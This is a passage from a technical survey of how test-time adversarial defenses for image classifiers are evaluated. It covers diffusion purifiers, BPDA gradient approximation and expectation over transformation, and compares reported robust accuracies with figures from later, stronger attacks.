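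*DiffAttack* added a loss at intermediate denoising steps to disrupt the whole denoising trajectory, and lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a new purifier, first re-attacked DiffPure with a larger classifier and lowered its accuracy from the original 71.29% to 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu et al., 2024) used checkpointing to get exact gradients but still measured 62.11%.

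That last figure puzzled Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, because an attack with exact gradients should not do 15 points worse than one with approximate gradients. They wrote their own checkpointing code and ran AutoAttack on 256 images for just 10 steps, with 128 noise samples per gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 48.05%.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
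|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Segment-wise | AutoAttack with per-step losses | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues | Checkpointed | AutoAttack | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed | AutoAttack | 48.05% |

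All rows use CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255, the same classifier architecture and one scored run per image. With 256 to 512 images, the standard error is two to three points, so the three lowest figures are effectively the same. Three quite different attacks produced them, so about 47% is a fairly solid estimate of DiffPure's accuracy under single-run scoring, though it is still an upper bound.

### Errors in exact-gradient code

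Kassis and colleagues list several faults in earlier checkpointing code, including a rounding error. A popular solver library stores time as a tensor, while checkpointing code that recomputes the steps may use ordinary floating-point numbers. The two time values gradually diverge, so the backward pass calls the diffusion network at slightly wrong times. On one CIFAR-10 image, the relative error in the gradient reached 100% at $t^* = 0.1$. Kassis and colleagues say only that earlier attacks "likely" built on this library, so the measurement does not prove that this fault caused any particular inflated robustness figure.

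Kassis and colleagues found more persuasive evidence that something was wrong with the original code when they replicated Liu and colleagues' stricter test. That test purifies the final adversarial image 20 times and counts any error as a success for the attacker. With 20 attack steps and 10 noise samples per gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 56.25% under the original code and 30.86% under the new code. Both used the same setup, so a larger number of samples can't explain the 25-point difference.

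The usual fault in attacks on guided purifiers is a missing gradient path. GDMP uses a gradient to guide its output towards the incoming image, so differentiating through the guidance requires second derivatives. Earlier attack code dropped these, as happened with CLIPure. MimicDiffusion, another guided purifier, starts from pure noise, and the incoming image affects its output only through the guidance. An attack without second derivatives therefore has almost no useful gradient, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing path restored, 25.78% of images were still classified correctly by a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% were classified correctly in every run.

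### One run, repeated runs or a vote

Suppose the defended system misclassifies an adversarial image in a fraction $q$ of its runs. If the attacker can submit the image $N$ times and needs only one error, the defense succeeds only if it classifies the image correctly every time, which has probability $(1-q)^N$. The defender can instead purify each image $N$ times and return the most common label, which improves accuracy when $q$ is below one half and reduces it when $q$ is above. The last column below assumes that all wrong runs give the same label.

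| Error rate per run | Survives one run | Survives ten submissions | Survives a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations should count repeated submissions, because someone trying to log in under a false identity needs to succeed only once. Against DiffPure, 46.3% of their adversarial images succeeded on some runs and failed on others, so a single run is a poor test of such images. They ran each image ten times and counted it as robust only if all ten classifications were correct.

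DiffHammer is based on the observation that different noise draws can have different weak points, so averaging all the gradients may yield a direction that works for none of them. It estimates which purification runs share a weak point and gives those runs more weight. It also averages the gradients at the purifier's output and sends only the combined gradient back through the purifier, which saves a lot of compute. With a large classifier, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's ten-run score to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for PGD in the same study.

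Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code stored states from one step size and applied gradients meant for another. With corrected code, robust accuracy was 17.19% under AutoAttack and 10.16% under DiffHammer. They attributed such differences to chance, but seven points on 256 images is more than two standard errors, and an attack that concentrates on vulnerable runs should do well when one misclassified run is enough for it to succeed. Under a majority vote, DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure shrank to three images (38.28% against 39.45%), and on GDMP it did clearly worse than AutoAttack (25.39% against 16.80%).

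Part of the apparent damage in these ten-run scores comes from the defense's own random mistakes. Wang and colleagues also ran DiffPure ten times on clean images, and only 76.56% were classified correctly in all ten runs, although the average run was correct on 90.98%. Kassis and colleagues report a single-run clean accuracy of 89.06% next to the ten-run score under attack, which makes the attack look stronger than it was.

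The way both groups count successes can also inflate the attack's success rate. They make ten runs at every step of the attack and record a success if any run at any step produces an error, which allows up to 1,000 runs over 100 steps. An image that causes an error in 1% of runs would cause no errors in ten real submissions about 90% of the time, but would almost certainly cause at least one in 1,000 runs. Fixing the final adversarial image and then scoring it on fresh noise gives a cleaner estimate. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) does this for purifiers that process images of web-shop pages.

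Kassis and colleagues also varied the number of runs, using AutoAttack for up to 100 steps:

| Runs per attack step | DiffPure, any error counts | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, any error counts | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

For DiffPure, the any-error score barely changed between 10 runs and 128. About one image in six was classified correctly in all 128 runs at every step of the attack, so the accuracy on at least those images doesn't come from lucky draws. Voting brought a real gain, but 128 runs took 26.53 seconds per prediction on an A100 GPU.

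A defender who classifies each image once should report the error rate over many runs, and also the ten-submission figure if an attacker can try again. The voted figure applies only to a system that uses voting.

### Randomness as an explanation

Defenders first attributed DiffPure's robustness to projection, reasoning that the diffusion model has learned what natural images look like and so should output one. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defense's actual random draws and concluded that these purifiers can't remove adversarial perturbations. They attribute the robustness instead to the randomness, which keeps an attacker who doesn't know the draws from finding an effective direction. A standard white-box attacker doesn't know them, so the test helps explain the robustness but doesn't refute a standard white-box claim. They propose also training the diffusion model on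 adversarial perturbations.

Nie and colleagues' results seem to support the randomness view. Robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86% when they kept the same diffusion model but made its denoising steps deterministic instead of random. But they measured both figures with the adjoint method, whose gradients may have been better for the deterministic version. Stronger attacks have since reduced the random version's robust accuracy to about 47%, which leaves about seven points of the 31-point gap, and perhaps more if the deterministic version would also lose accuracy under those attacks.

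Randomness alone is not enough to make purification robust. Nie and colleagues tried another random sampler that used the diffusion network only at its lowest noise level, and its robust accuracy was 38.54%. GDMP purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times in a row with fresh noise, but it is much weaker than DiffPure.

The voting results suggest that randomness helps DiffPure mainly by smoothing its decisions, rather than by making each answer unpredictable. Voting over 128 runs raised its accuracy from 35.16% to 47.72%, even though the attacker also averaged each gradient over 128 samples. If unpredictability were the main source of robustness, voting should have weakened the defense, because a vote over that many runs gives nearly the same answer every time. Smoothing would explain the increase, since combining the answers for many noisy copies makes the decision less sensitive to any one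 perturbation.

Kassis and colleagues go further and claim to have refuted the projection argument mathematically. Their theorem shows that gradients averaged over enough runs follow the expected error of the whole defense, including the diffusion network. This is a good reason to attack with averaged gradients, but it doesn't show that the attack will succeed on a given image. The measured accuracies are much stronger evidence against the defense than the theorem is.

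They also suggest that future purifiers might follow random dynamics hidden from the attacker. Such a secret would have to meet the conditions for a key described earlier.

### Standing against adversarial training

DiffPure now scores below the adversarially trained network it originally beat. The original scores were 70.64% for DiffPure and 65.24% for that network on the same 512 CIFAR-10 images, but DiffPure's single-run accuracy is now about 47%. Voting over 128 runs doesn't close the gap. With the larger classifier, it gives DiffPure 47.72%, while Nie and colleagues measured 66.60% for an adversarially trained network of that size. Both adversarially trained networks date from 2021 or earlier.

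On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the results are more mixed. Kassis and colleagues used 100 attack steps, 16 noise samples per gradient and a vote of eight runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 29.69% with a WideResNet classifier and 32.81% with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Nie and colleagues report 39.25% and 35.50% for the adversarially trained counterparts. With DeiT-S, the gap is within the sampling error of 256 images, and DiffPure's clean accuracy is about ten points higher.

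Kassis and colleagues' most destructive attack limits changes to an image by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of capping the change per pixel. It applies learned filters that alter neighbouring pixels together, and these smooth changes survive DiffPure's noise better than pixel-level ones do. Even with voting, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Because the threat model is different, this result doesn't refute claims of robustness under an 8/255 per-pixel budget. It doesn't favour adversarial training either, since accuracy was 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure.

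Newer purifiers may do better. Wesego and Rooshenas report 0.0% accuracy for a DiffPure variant under the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, and considerably higher accuracy for a version of TARO-2. TARO-2's accuracy of about 71% under full-gradient AutoAttack would put it above the adversarially trained networks of 2021. But that figure comes from its inventors, and DiffPure's first reported accuracy was also about 71%.

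*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) now offers exact gradients for random, iterative purifiers in general, but some evaluations from 2026 still avoid them because they take too much compute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, attacks its own purifier with BPDA, averaged over the noise, instead of backpropagating through the denoising process. On images, the same method left DiffPure with 81% robust accuracy, about 34 points more than under stronger attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this weakness to BPDA's usual assumption that the purifier returns roughly its input, which fails because diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images.

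Some evaluations also save compute by using few noise draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* averages over just two per attack step. Kassis and colleagues found, on one CIFAR-10 image, that the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws.

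## Approximating the backward pass when gradients fail

Some defenses contain a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or a purification update that moves the input by the sign of a gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker still use gradients against them. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a simpler function in the backward pass. The attack's success depends on how well that function approximates the defense. Attackers usually choose the identity function, which treats the defense as if it returned its input unchanged, but this approximation can fail badly.

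### The algorithm

Let $D$ be the defense, $f$ the classifier and $B$ the differentiable substitute. Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Run the real defense to get $z = D(x^t)$, and compute the loss $L(f(z), y)$.
2. Backpropagate through the classifier only, which gives $g = \nabla_z L(f(z), y)$.
3. Carry $g$ back to the image through the substitute: $\hat g = J_B^\top g$, where $J_B$ is the Jacobian of $B$ at $x^t$.
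4. Take an ordinary PGD step along $\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$.

With the identity as the backward approximation, $J_B = I$ and part 3 disappears. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and uses it to update the unpurified one.

Athalye and colleagues stress that the substitute should be used only in the backward pass. Using it in both passes was useless against PixelDefend and, against thermometer encoding, many times less effective than using it only in the backward pass. A surrogate in both passes can still work if it shares the defense's weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, perturbations computed entirely on a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps had an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255 against filters, compression and diffusion purifiers.

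In its first tests, the identity approximation was enough to bypass JPEG compression and the rounding of pixel values to fewer levels. It also avoided PixelDefend's vanishing gradients and cut that defense's accuracy to 9%. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image a generative network can produce, BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues had shown that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have no robustness, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 55% accuracy reflected real robustness.

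### When the identity points the wrong way

Write $J$ for the true Jacobian of the defense. If the attacker uses the identity and takes a small sign step of size $\alpha$, the loss of the defended system changes by about

$$\alpha\, g^\top J\, \mathrm{sign}(g) .$$

The identity doesn't have to be accurate for the attack to make progress. This number only has to be positive.

Athalye and colleagues justify using the identity by the condition $D(x) \approx x$, meaning that the purified image stays close to the input. How close it must stay depends on the attacker's perturbation budget. Suppose the purifier never changes a pixel by more than 2 of the 256 levels. If the attacker raises a pixel by 8 levels, the purified pixel must rise by at least 4. If the purifier may change each pixel by 8 levels, the same attack could instead lower the purified pixel by as much as 8.

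Suppose a purifier takes one inner step towards a low point at 0.5 and overshoots, so that its true derivative is −0.5. It maps a pixel at 0.52 to 0.49. Suppose also that the classifier's loss rises with the purified value at a slope of 4. An attacker who uses the identity for the backward pass raises the pixel by the full 8/255, to 0.551. The purified value drops to 0.474 and the loss falls by about 0.06. Lowering the pixel by the same amount would have raised the loss by 0.06.

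The derivative had the wrong sign even though the purified pixel was only 0.03 from its input, less than the attacker's budget of 0.031. More attack steps don't help because the classifier's gradient still points upwards, which keeps the pixel at the wrong end of its allowed range.

An image can contain both pixels with positive derivatives and pixels with negative ones. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 0.9 and another has −0.5. If the classifier's gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, a step computed with the identity approximation raises the loss by 2.2 per unit of step size, compared with 3.2 for the best step. If the two gradients are swapped, the identity step lowers the loss by 0.6. The first case is harder to notice in practice because the attack still succeeds on some images, so the measured robustness looks plausible.

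Researchers often respond to a doubtful gradient by running more steps. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a purifier, acknowledges that the identity gives only an approximate gradient and uses up to 200 steps to compensate. Extra steps help when the errors vary between steps and cancel out, but they don't remove a consistent error. Yoon and colleagues found that going from 40 to 100 BPDA steps lowered the accuracy of their score-based purifier by only 0.30 points. Exact gradients later cut the same defense's accuracy by more than half, so the small change did not mean that the attack had found the worst case.

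*PurSAMERE* justifies using BPDA by citing clipping and iterative optimisation, although neither rules out exact gradients. For diffusion purifiers, the usual reason is that exact gradients take too much time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives this reason for using the identity as the purifier's backward pass, and acknowledges that doing so ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient.

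### Better substitutes

For a hard operation, a smooth version of the same operation is usually the natural choice. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones that record which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code jumps at the thresholds and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero or undefined. For the threshold $k/l$, Athalye and colleagues used the derivative of

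$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1),$$

which has slope 1 once the pixel is above the threshold. The defense's inventors had designed their own attack for the discrete code, and it left 50% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. BPDA with the smooth version left 0%. When the inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their attack and 30% under BPDA, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The same approach works for defenses that decide whether to intervene on an image, including several for CLIP.

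If there is no obvious formula for the approximation, an attacker can train a network to imitate the defense and differentiate the network instead. However, training on pairs of inputs and outputs only teaches the network to match the defense's outputs, and the attack needs its derivatives. If a purifier changes images only slightly, a network can imitate it with low error by learning something close to the identity. The unsuccessful first attack in *Keep It Real*, described earlier, used a learned substitute of this kind. Training on pairs of nearby images and penalising errors in how the output changes between them would suit the attack better.

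Iterative purifiers offer another option, because they produce a series of images $z_1, \dots, z_N$ on the way to the final one. The attacker can average the classifier's gradient over all of them:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_{z_t} L(f(z_t), y) .$$

This still ignores the purifier's own derivatives. But it pushes the whole path towards misclassification, so the attack relies less on predicting exactly where the purifier will stop.

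### Closed-loop control

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) correct a network's internal activations during inference. Beforehand, they fit a low-dimensional model of the activations that clean images produce at several layers, for instance with principal component analysis. The reconstruction loss, which is the distance between an activation and its reconstruction from that model, measures how unusual the activation is. For each image, the defense adds a correction $u_t$ to the activations of each layer $t$. It starts the corrections at zero and adjusts them all by gradient descent to reduce the total reconstruction loss. At $\epsilon = 2/255$ on CIFAR-10, they report 50% accuracy under PGD, against 0% for the uncorrected model.

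They thought adaptive attacks were infeasible because an effective perturbation would have to produce zero reconstruction loss at every layer, so that the defense had nothing to correct. They also thought gradient-based attacks could not guarantee finding one, which left only a search backwards through the layers that would take an extreme amount of computation.

Croce and colleagues reply that the defense can fail while its corrections are not zero, and that an attacker can approximate gradients that are hard to compute. Chen and colleagues' own results support the first point. Their PGD attack knew nothing of the defense and made no attempt to lower the reconstruction loss, yet the defended network still got half the images wrong. Their theory points the same way. For a linear network with orthogonal layers, they prove that the squared error after $t$ layers is

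$$a^{2t}\,\|\delta_\perp\|^2 + \|\delta_\parallel\|^2,$$

where $\delta_\parallel$ is the part of the perturbation inside the subspace of clean data, $\delta_\perp$ is the rest, and $a$ is a constant below 1. The defense shrinks $\delta_\perp$ and leaves $\delta_\parallel$ untouched. An attacker can therefore accept some reconstruction loss and still do all the damage that $\delta_\parallel$ allows.

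To attack the defense, Croce and colleagues let it compute its final corrections, treat these as constants, and backpropagate through the last forward pass. This ignores how the corrections depend on the image, but the linear case suggests why the approximation is good enough. In that case, one correction multiplies $\delta_\parallel$ by 1 and $\delta_\perp$ by $a$, so neither component changes sign. An attacker who ignores the correction wastes some of the budget on $\delta_\perp$ but never perturbs the image in the wrong direction.

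The original settings were not fully documented, so Croce and colleagues trained their own network and searched for a configuration that roughly matched the published results, though their version was weaker than the original from the start.

| Attack at 2/255 | Accuracy with closed-loop control |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| PGD on the static model, 20 steps | 34.5% |
| PGD with BPDA, 20 steps | 9.5% |
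| APGD with BPDA, 100 steps | 5.6% |

The two PGD attacks used the same number of steps, so the 25-point drop between them comes from attacking the defended network instead of the static one, and a crude gradient was enough to produce it.

### Self-supervised purification

*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) purifies an image by lowering an auxiliary loss that needs no label. In its strongest CIFAR-10 variant, this loss is the squared distance between the classifier's logits for the image and for a flipped and cropped copy. The purifier takes five sign steps of 4/255 within a set limit. It repeats this for several limits (eleven in the version that Croce and colleagues tested) and keeps the result with the lowest auxiliary loss. Both the sign steps and this selection block useful derivatives.

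The reported accuracy was 51.02% under a single-step gradient attack computed on the static model and 51.42% under 20-step PGD. These figures were already suspicious because 20-step PGD should lower accuracy clearly more than a single-step attack.

Shi and colleagues did try an attack that took the defense into account. It maximised

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) - \beta\, L_{\mathrm{aux}}(x+\delta),$$

with $\beta$ as a trade-off, to find misclassified images that already had a low auxiliary loss. Accuracy with the label-consistency purifier rose as $\beta$ increased, and they concluded that knowing the defense gives an attacker no straightforward advantage. But this objective never runs the purifier. It looks for images that the purifier would leave alone, much as Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker must, when all the attacker needs is for the purified image to be misclassified. Shi and colleagues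 themselves explain that the extra term interferes with the classification gradient, which is a fault in the attack.

Croce and colleagues instead ran the purifier and averaged the classifier's gradients over its intermediate images. After 1,000 APGD steps, accuracy fell to 3.7%, from 83.7% on clean images. The static model's accuracy under attack was 0.0%. They give no result for the plain identity approximation with the same number of steps, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed. Averaging seems well suited to this defense because a small change to the input can switch which of the eleven results the purifier keeps, and the attack is meant to make every intermediate image adversarial.

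### AID-Purifier

In *AID-Purifier*, Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) train a discriminator to tell clean images from perturbed ones, using activations from two layers of the classifier. At inference, the purifier takes sign steps that lower the discriminator's estimate that the image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. They present it mainly as an add-on for adversarially trained networks, and claim a modest gain on those networks, from 51.64% to 52.65%. Their adaptive attack combined the classification loss with the discriminator's loss, as Shi and colleagues' attack did, and was no more effective than an attack that ignored the defense.

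Croce and colleagues attacked the static models with AutoAttack, then the purified models with transferred perturbations and with APGD and BPDA:

| Model and attack | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | SVHN at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, AutoAttack | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| Purified, transfer attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| Purified, APGD with BPDA | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the purifier appears to gain seven to nine points under the transfer attack but loses about five under the direct attack. A purifier can do harm because it also changes the image. If the attacker and the purifier can each change the image by up to 8/255, the classifier may receive an image up to 16/255 away from the original. The attacker influences both changes, while the static model receives an image with only the attacker's change of up to 8/255.

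SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is the exception. The purified model still had 25.0% accuracy after a longer attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, more than twice the static model's accuracy. But the purifier was partly repairing a badly trained network. Hwang and colleagues report that the static model classified only 67.39% of clean images correctly, and that the purifier raised this to 89.20%. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach over 40% robust accuracy on SVHN without a purifier. The purified model's accuracy also fell four points under the longer attack, which suggests that a stronger attack could push it below 25.0%.

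### Checking the approximation

A BPDA attack should record the loss of the whole defended system, $\ell(x) = L(f(D(x)), y)$, at every step. The exact forward pass already computes this loss. If it stays flat or falls while the classifier's gradient is large, the substitute for the backward pass is wrong. With APGD, this failure can look like convergence, because a useless substitute makes the attack keep shrinking its steps and settle close to its starting point.

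Finite differences give a more precise test. Take the attack's own step direction $s = \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ and compare the actual rise in the loss with the predicted one:

$$\rho = \frac{\ell(x + \alpha s) - \ell(x)}{\alpha \|\hat g\|_1} .$$

An accurate substitute gives a value near 1 for small steps. The overshooting purifier gives −0.5, and the two-pixel example gives 0.55 or −0.15, depending on which pixel has the larger gradient. As with the earlier finite-difference check, it is best to fix the random seed and set $\alpha$ to the attack's real step size.

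A small positive $\rho$ is ambiguous, because the purifier may be damping perturbations or the substitute may be wrong for many pixels. An evaluator can find out by pushing blocks of pixels up and down and comparing the sign of each change in loss with the sign that $\hat g$ predicts. If the signs agree only about half the time, the substitute contains no information about direction.

An evaluator can test the identity approximation on the purifier alone, without a classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds random noise of plus or minus 16/255 to every pixel and records which purified pixels move by more than 2/255. Its main label, "sensitive", doesn't distinguish pixels that move with the noise from pixels that move against it. An evaluator needs that distinction to decide whether to use the identity, and can get it by correlating the sign of the noise with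 the change in the output.

These tests cover only a few points, so it also helps to run full attacks with several substitutes and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. Large differences in accuracy between substitutes are a warning sign. For the guided diffusion purifier GDMP, accuracy was more than 50 points lower under Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients than under BPDA. Agreement between substitutes is weaker evidence, particularly if they all leave out the same part of the defense.

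Raising the budget helps detect such a shared error. Athalye and colleagues point out that any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0% when the attacker can change the image without limit, so an attack that levels off above 0% is failing to optimise properly. The attack using the learned substitute in *Keep It Real* levelled off above 0% at a budget of 64/255.

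## Averaging over the defense's randomness

Many test-time defenses draw new random numbers each time they process an image, so the same image can get a different answer on each run. A perturbation computed from the gradient of one run may therefore fail on another. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. If an attack averages over too few draws, it can fail against a weak defense and lead evaluators to overestimate the defense's robustness.

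### One draw and the next

Each gradient has a part that all draws share and a part specific to its own draw, which averages to zero over draws. Suppose that, for every pixel value, the specific part is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the shared part has magnitude $0.1\sigma$. A sign step of size $\alpha$ along a single gradient raises the loss for that draw by about $0.80\,\alpha\sigma$ per pixel value. The same step raises the loss for a fresh draw by only $0.008\,\alpha\sigma$ on average, a hundredth as much. A step along the sign of the shared part would raise it by $0.1\,\alpha\sigma$ on average.

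EOT maximises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_r L(f(D(x;r)),y)$. At each step the attacker takes $K$ fresh draws and computes

$$\hat g_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(D(x;\, r_k)),\, y\big).$$

Athalye and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, which holds only if the defense's output changes continuously with the image. If a defense sets each pixel to 0 or 1 by comparing it with a random threshold, every run has a derivative of zero. The average of those derivatives is also zero, even though the pixel's expected output rises with its input. Against such a defense, the attacker needs an approximate backward pass as well as averaging.

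Averaging doesn't correct a bad gradient approximation either. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense that puts each image through a random series of operations such as blurring, cropping and adding noise. They attacked a version with only differentiable operations on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using EOT and a budget of 16/255. The defense's accuracy was 26.06% when the attack used exact gradients, 41.25% when it treated each operation as the identity in the backward pass, and 65.28% when it used networks trained to imitate the operations. BaRT's original evaluation had relied on such networks.

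### Averaging the loss or the outputs

A randomised defense may classify each image once, average the class probabilities over several runs, or take a majority vote. The usual form of EOT raises the average loss of single runs. An attack can instead average the outputs first and raise the loss of that average. With cross-entropy, the gradients of these two losses weight the runs very differently.

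Let $p_k$ be the probability of the correct class in run $k$, and $u_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$ its log-odds. The gradient of the average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (1-p_k)\,\nabla u_k ,$$

and the gradient of the loss of the averaged probabilities is

$$-\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\nabla u_k}{\sum_k p_k} .$$

Suppose one run is already fooled, with probability $p=0.01$ for the correct class, and another is still correct, with $p=0.9$. The gradient of the average loss gives the fooled run ten times the weight of the correct one, while the gradient of the loss of the averaged probabilities gives the correct run nine times the weight of the fooled one. The second gradient is better suited to a defense that votes, because the attacker has to fool most of the runs and gains nothing from more effort on runs that are already wrong. It matches exactly a defense that averages probabilities. It is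 also reasonable against a single-run defense, because it lowers the mean probability of the correct class, which is close to single-run accuracy when the model is confident.

The second gradient is a ratio of two averages, so it is biased when there are few samples, whereas the first is unbiased for any $K$. A margin loss on averaged logits avoids this bias as long as the same wrong class has the highest logit among the wrong classes in every sample. The margin is then a plain difference of logits, so averaging before or after the loss gives the same gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues found that losses on averaged logits beat ordinary EOT at every setting they tried, and that their best loss also had the least noisy gradients.

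### How many samples

If a coordinate's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across draws, the average of $K$ samples has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\mu\sqrt{K}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $\mu = 0.1\sigma$:

| Samples per step | Sign is right | Share of the best step's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
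| 4 | 58% | 16% |
| 16 | 66% | 31% |
| 64 | 79% | 58% |
| 200 | 92% | 84% |

According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluations typically use about 10 to 30 samples, which would get 62% to 71% of these signs right. The two draws per step in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* would get 56%. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of $\mu/\sigma$, so a coordinate with a mean of $0.01\sigma$ needs 20,000 samples to reach 92%. Such coordinates contribute less to the loss, though, so an attack can tolerate more sign errors in them.

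The ratio of 0.1 is an example, and an evaluator has to measure the real one. A simple way is to compute two independent $K$-sample gradients for the same image and count the coordinates where their signs match. At a ratio of 0.1, the signs would match on 55% of coordinates with $K=16$ and on 86% with $K=200$. A match rate near 50% means that each gradient is mostly noise.

### More samples or more steps

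An attack with $T$ steps and $K$ samples per step computes $TK$ gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for noisy gradient methods, in which the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $K$ samples divides the noise level $\sigma$ by $\sqrt K$, so the second term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{TK}$, which depends only on the total number of gradients. The first term shrinks only with more steps. By this estimate, an attacker with a fixed number of gradients should take many steps with few samples each.

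The result assumes a well-behaved loss and a suitable step size, but PGD's fixed step size can be far from suitable. Suppose the attacker uses one sample per step, steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and a pixel's gradient has the right sign 54% of the time. The pixel's value moves back and forth across its range, and its long-run average is only 26% of the way from the original value to the most harmful one. Taking more steps does not change that. Using 16 samples per step raises the average to 73%. Keeping one sample but cutting the step size to 0.25/255 raises it to 82%, although this takes several hundred steps.

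In the first of those attacks, the loss levels off and running the attack ten times longer doesn't change the accuracy, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the attack has converged and the model is robust.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reran several earlier attacks with one sample per step instead of 10 to 1,000. Against random cropping, the original attack had used 1,000 steps of 30 samples and succeeded on every image. With one sample per step and a step size a hundred times smaller, 1,000 steps still succeeded on 99.0% of images. Against random resizing and padding, the original attack had used 30,000 gradients, but 200 single-sample steps succeeded on every image. These defenses had too little randomness to stop ordinary PGD.

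Averaging did help when the noise was stronger. Gao and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5. This defense adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of 10 samples each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one sample each. Step size may explain part of the gap, because the step sizes they plot for this experiment, 2/255 and 4/255, are large relative to the budget of 8/255.

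The largest effect of a noisy attack comes from Sitawarin and colleagues' own random-transformation defense, which they had tuned for robustness:

| Attack on Imagenette, 16/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with 10-sample EOT | 85.46% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79% |
| Their improved attack | 6.34% |

The improved attack used the margin loss on averaged logits, gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, and added momentum. Momentum carries gradients over from earlier steps, so it also averages over the defense's random draws. Momentum without the new loss left the defense with 23% accuracy, and the other two changes without momentum left it with 51%. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller. The defense's accuracy was 33.83% against PGD with EOT and 29.91%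 against the improved attack.

AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops as soon as the model misclassifies an image. On a randomised model, the first error may be due to chance, in which case the attack returns a perturbation that fails on the next run.

### The attack on Hedge Defense

Hedge Defense, from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, perturbs each incoming image so as to attack all classes at once. For an image $x'$ it looks for

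$$\arg\max_{\|z-x'\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \sum_{c} -\log f_c(z),$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The sum is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so the defense pushes the image away from uncertain predictions. Wu and colleagues built it for adversarially trained classifiers. They argue that such training makes the correct class less sensitive to small changes than the wrong ones, so an attack on all classes mostly hurts the wrong ones.

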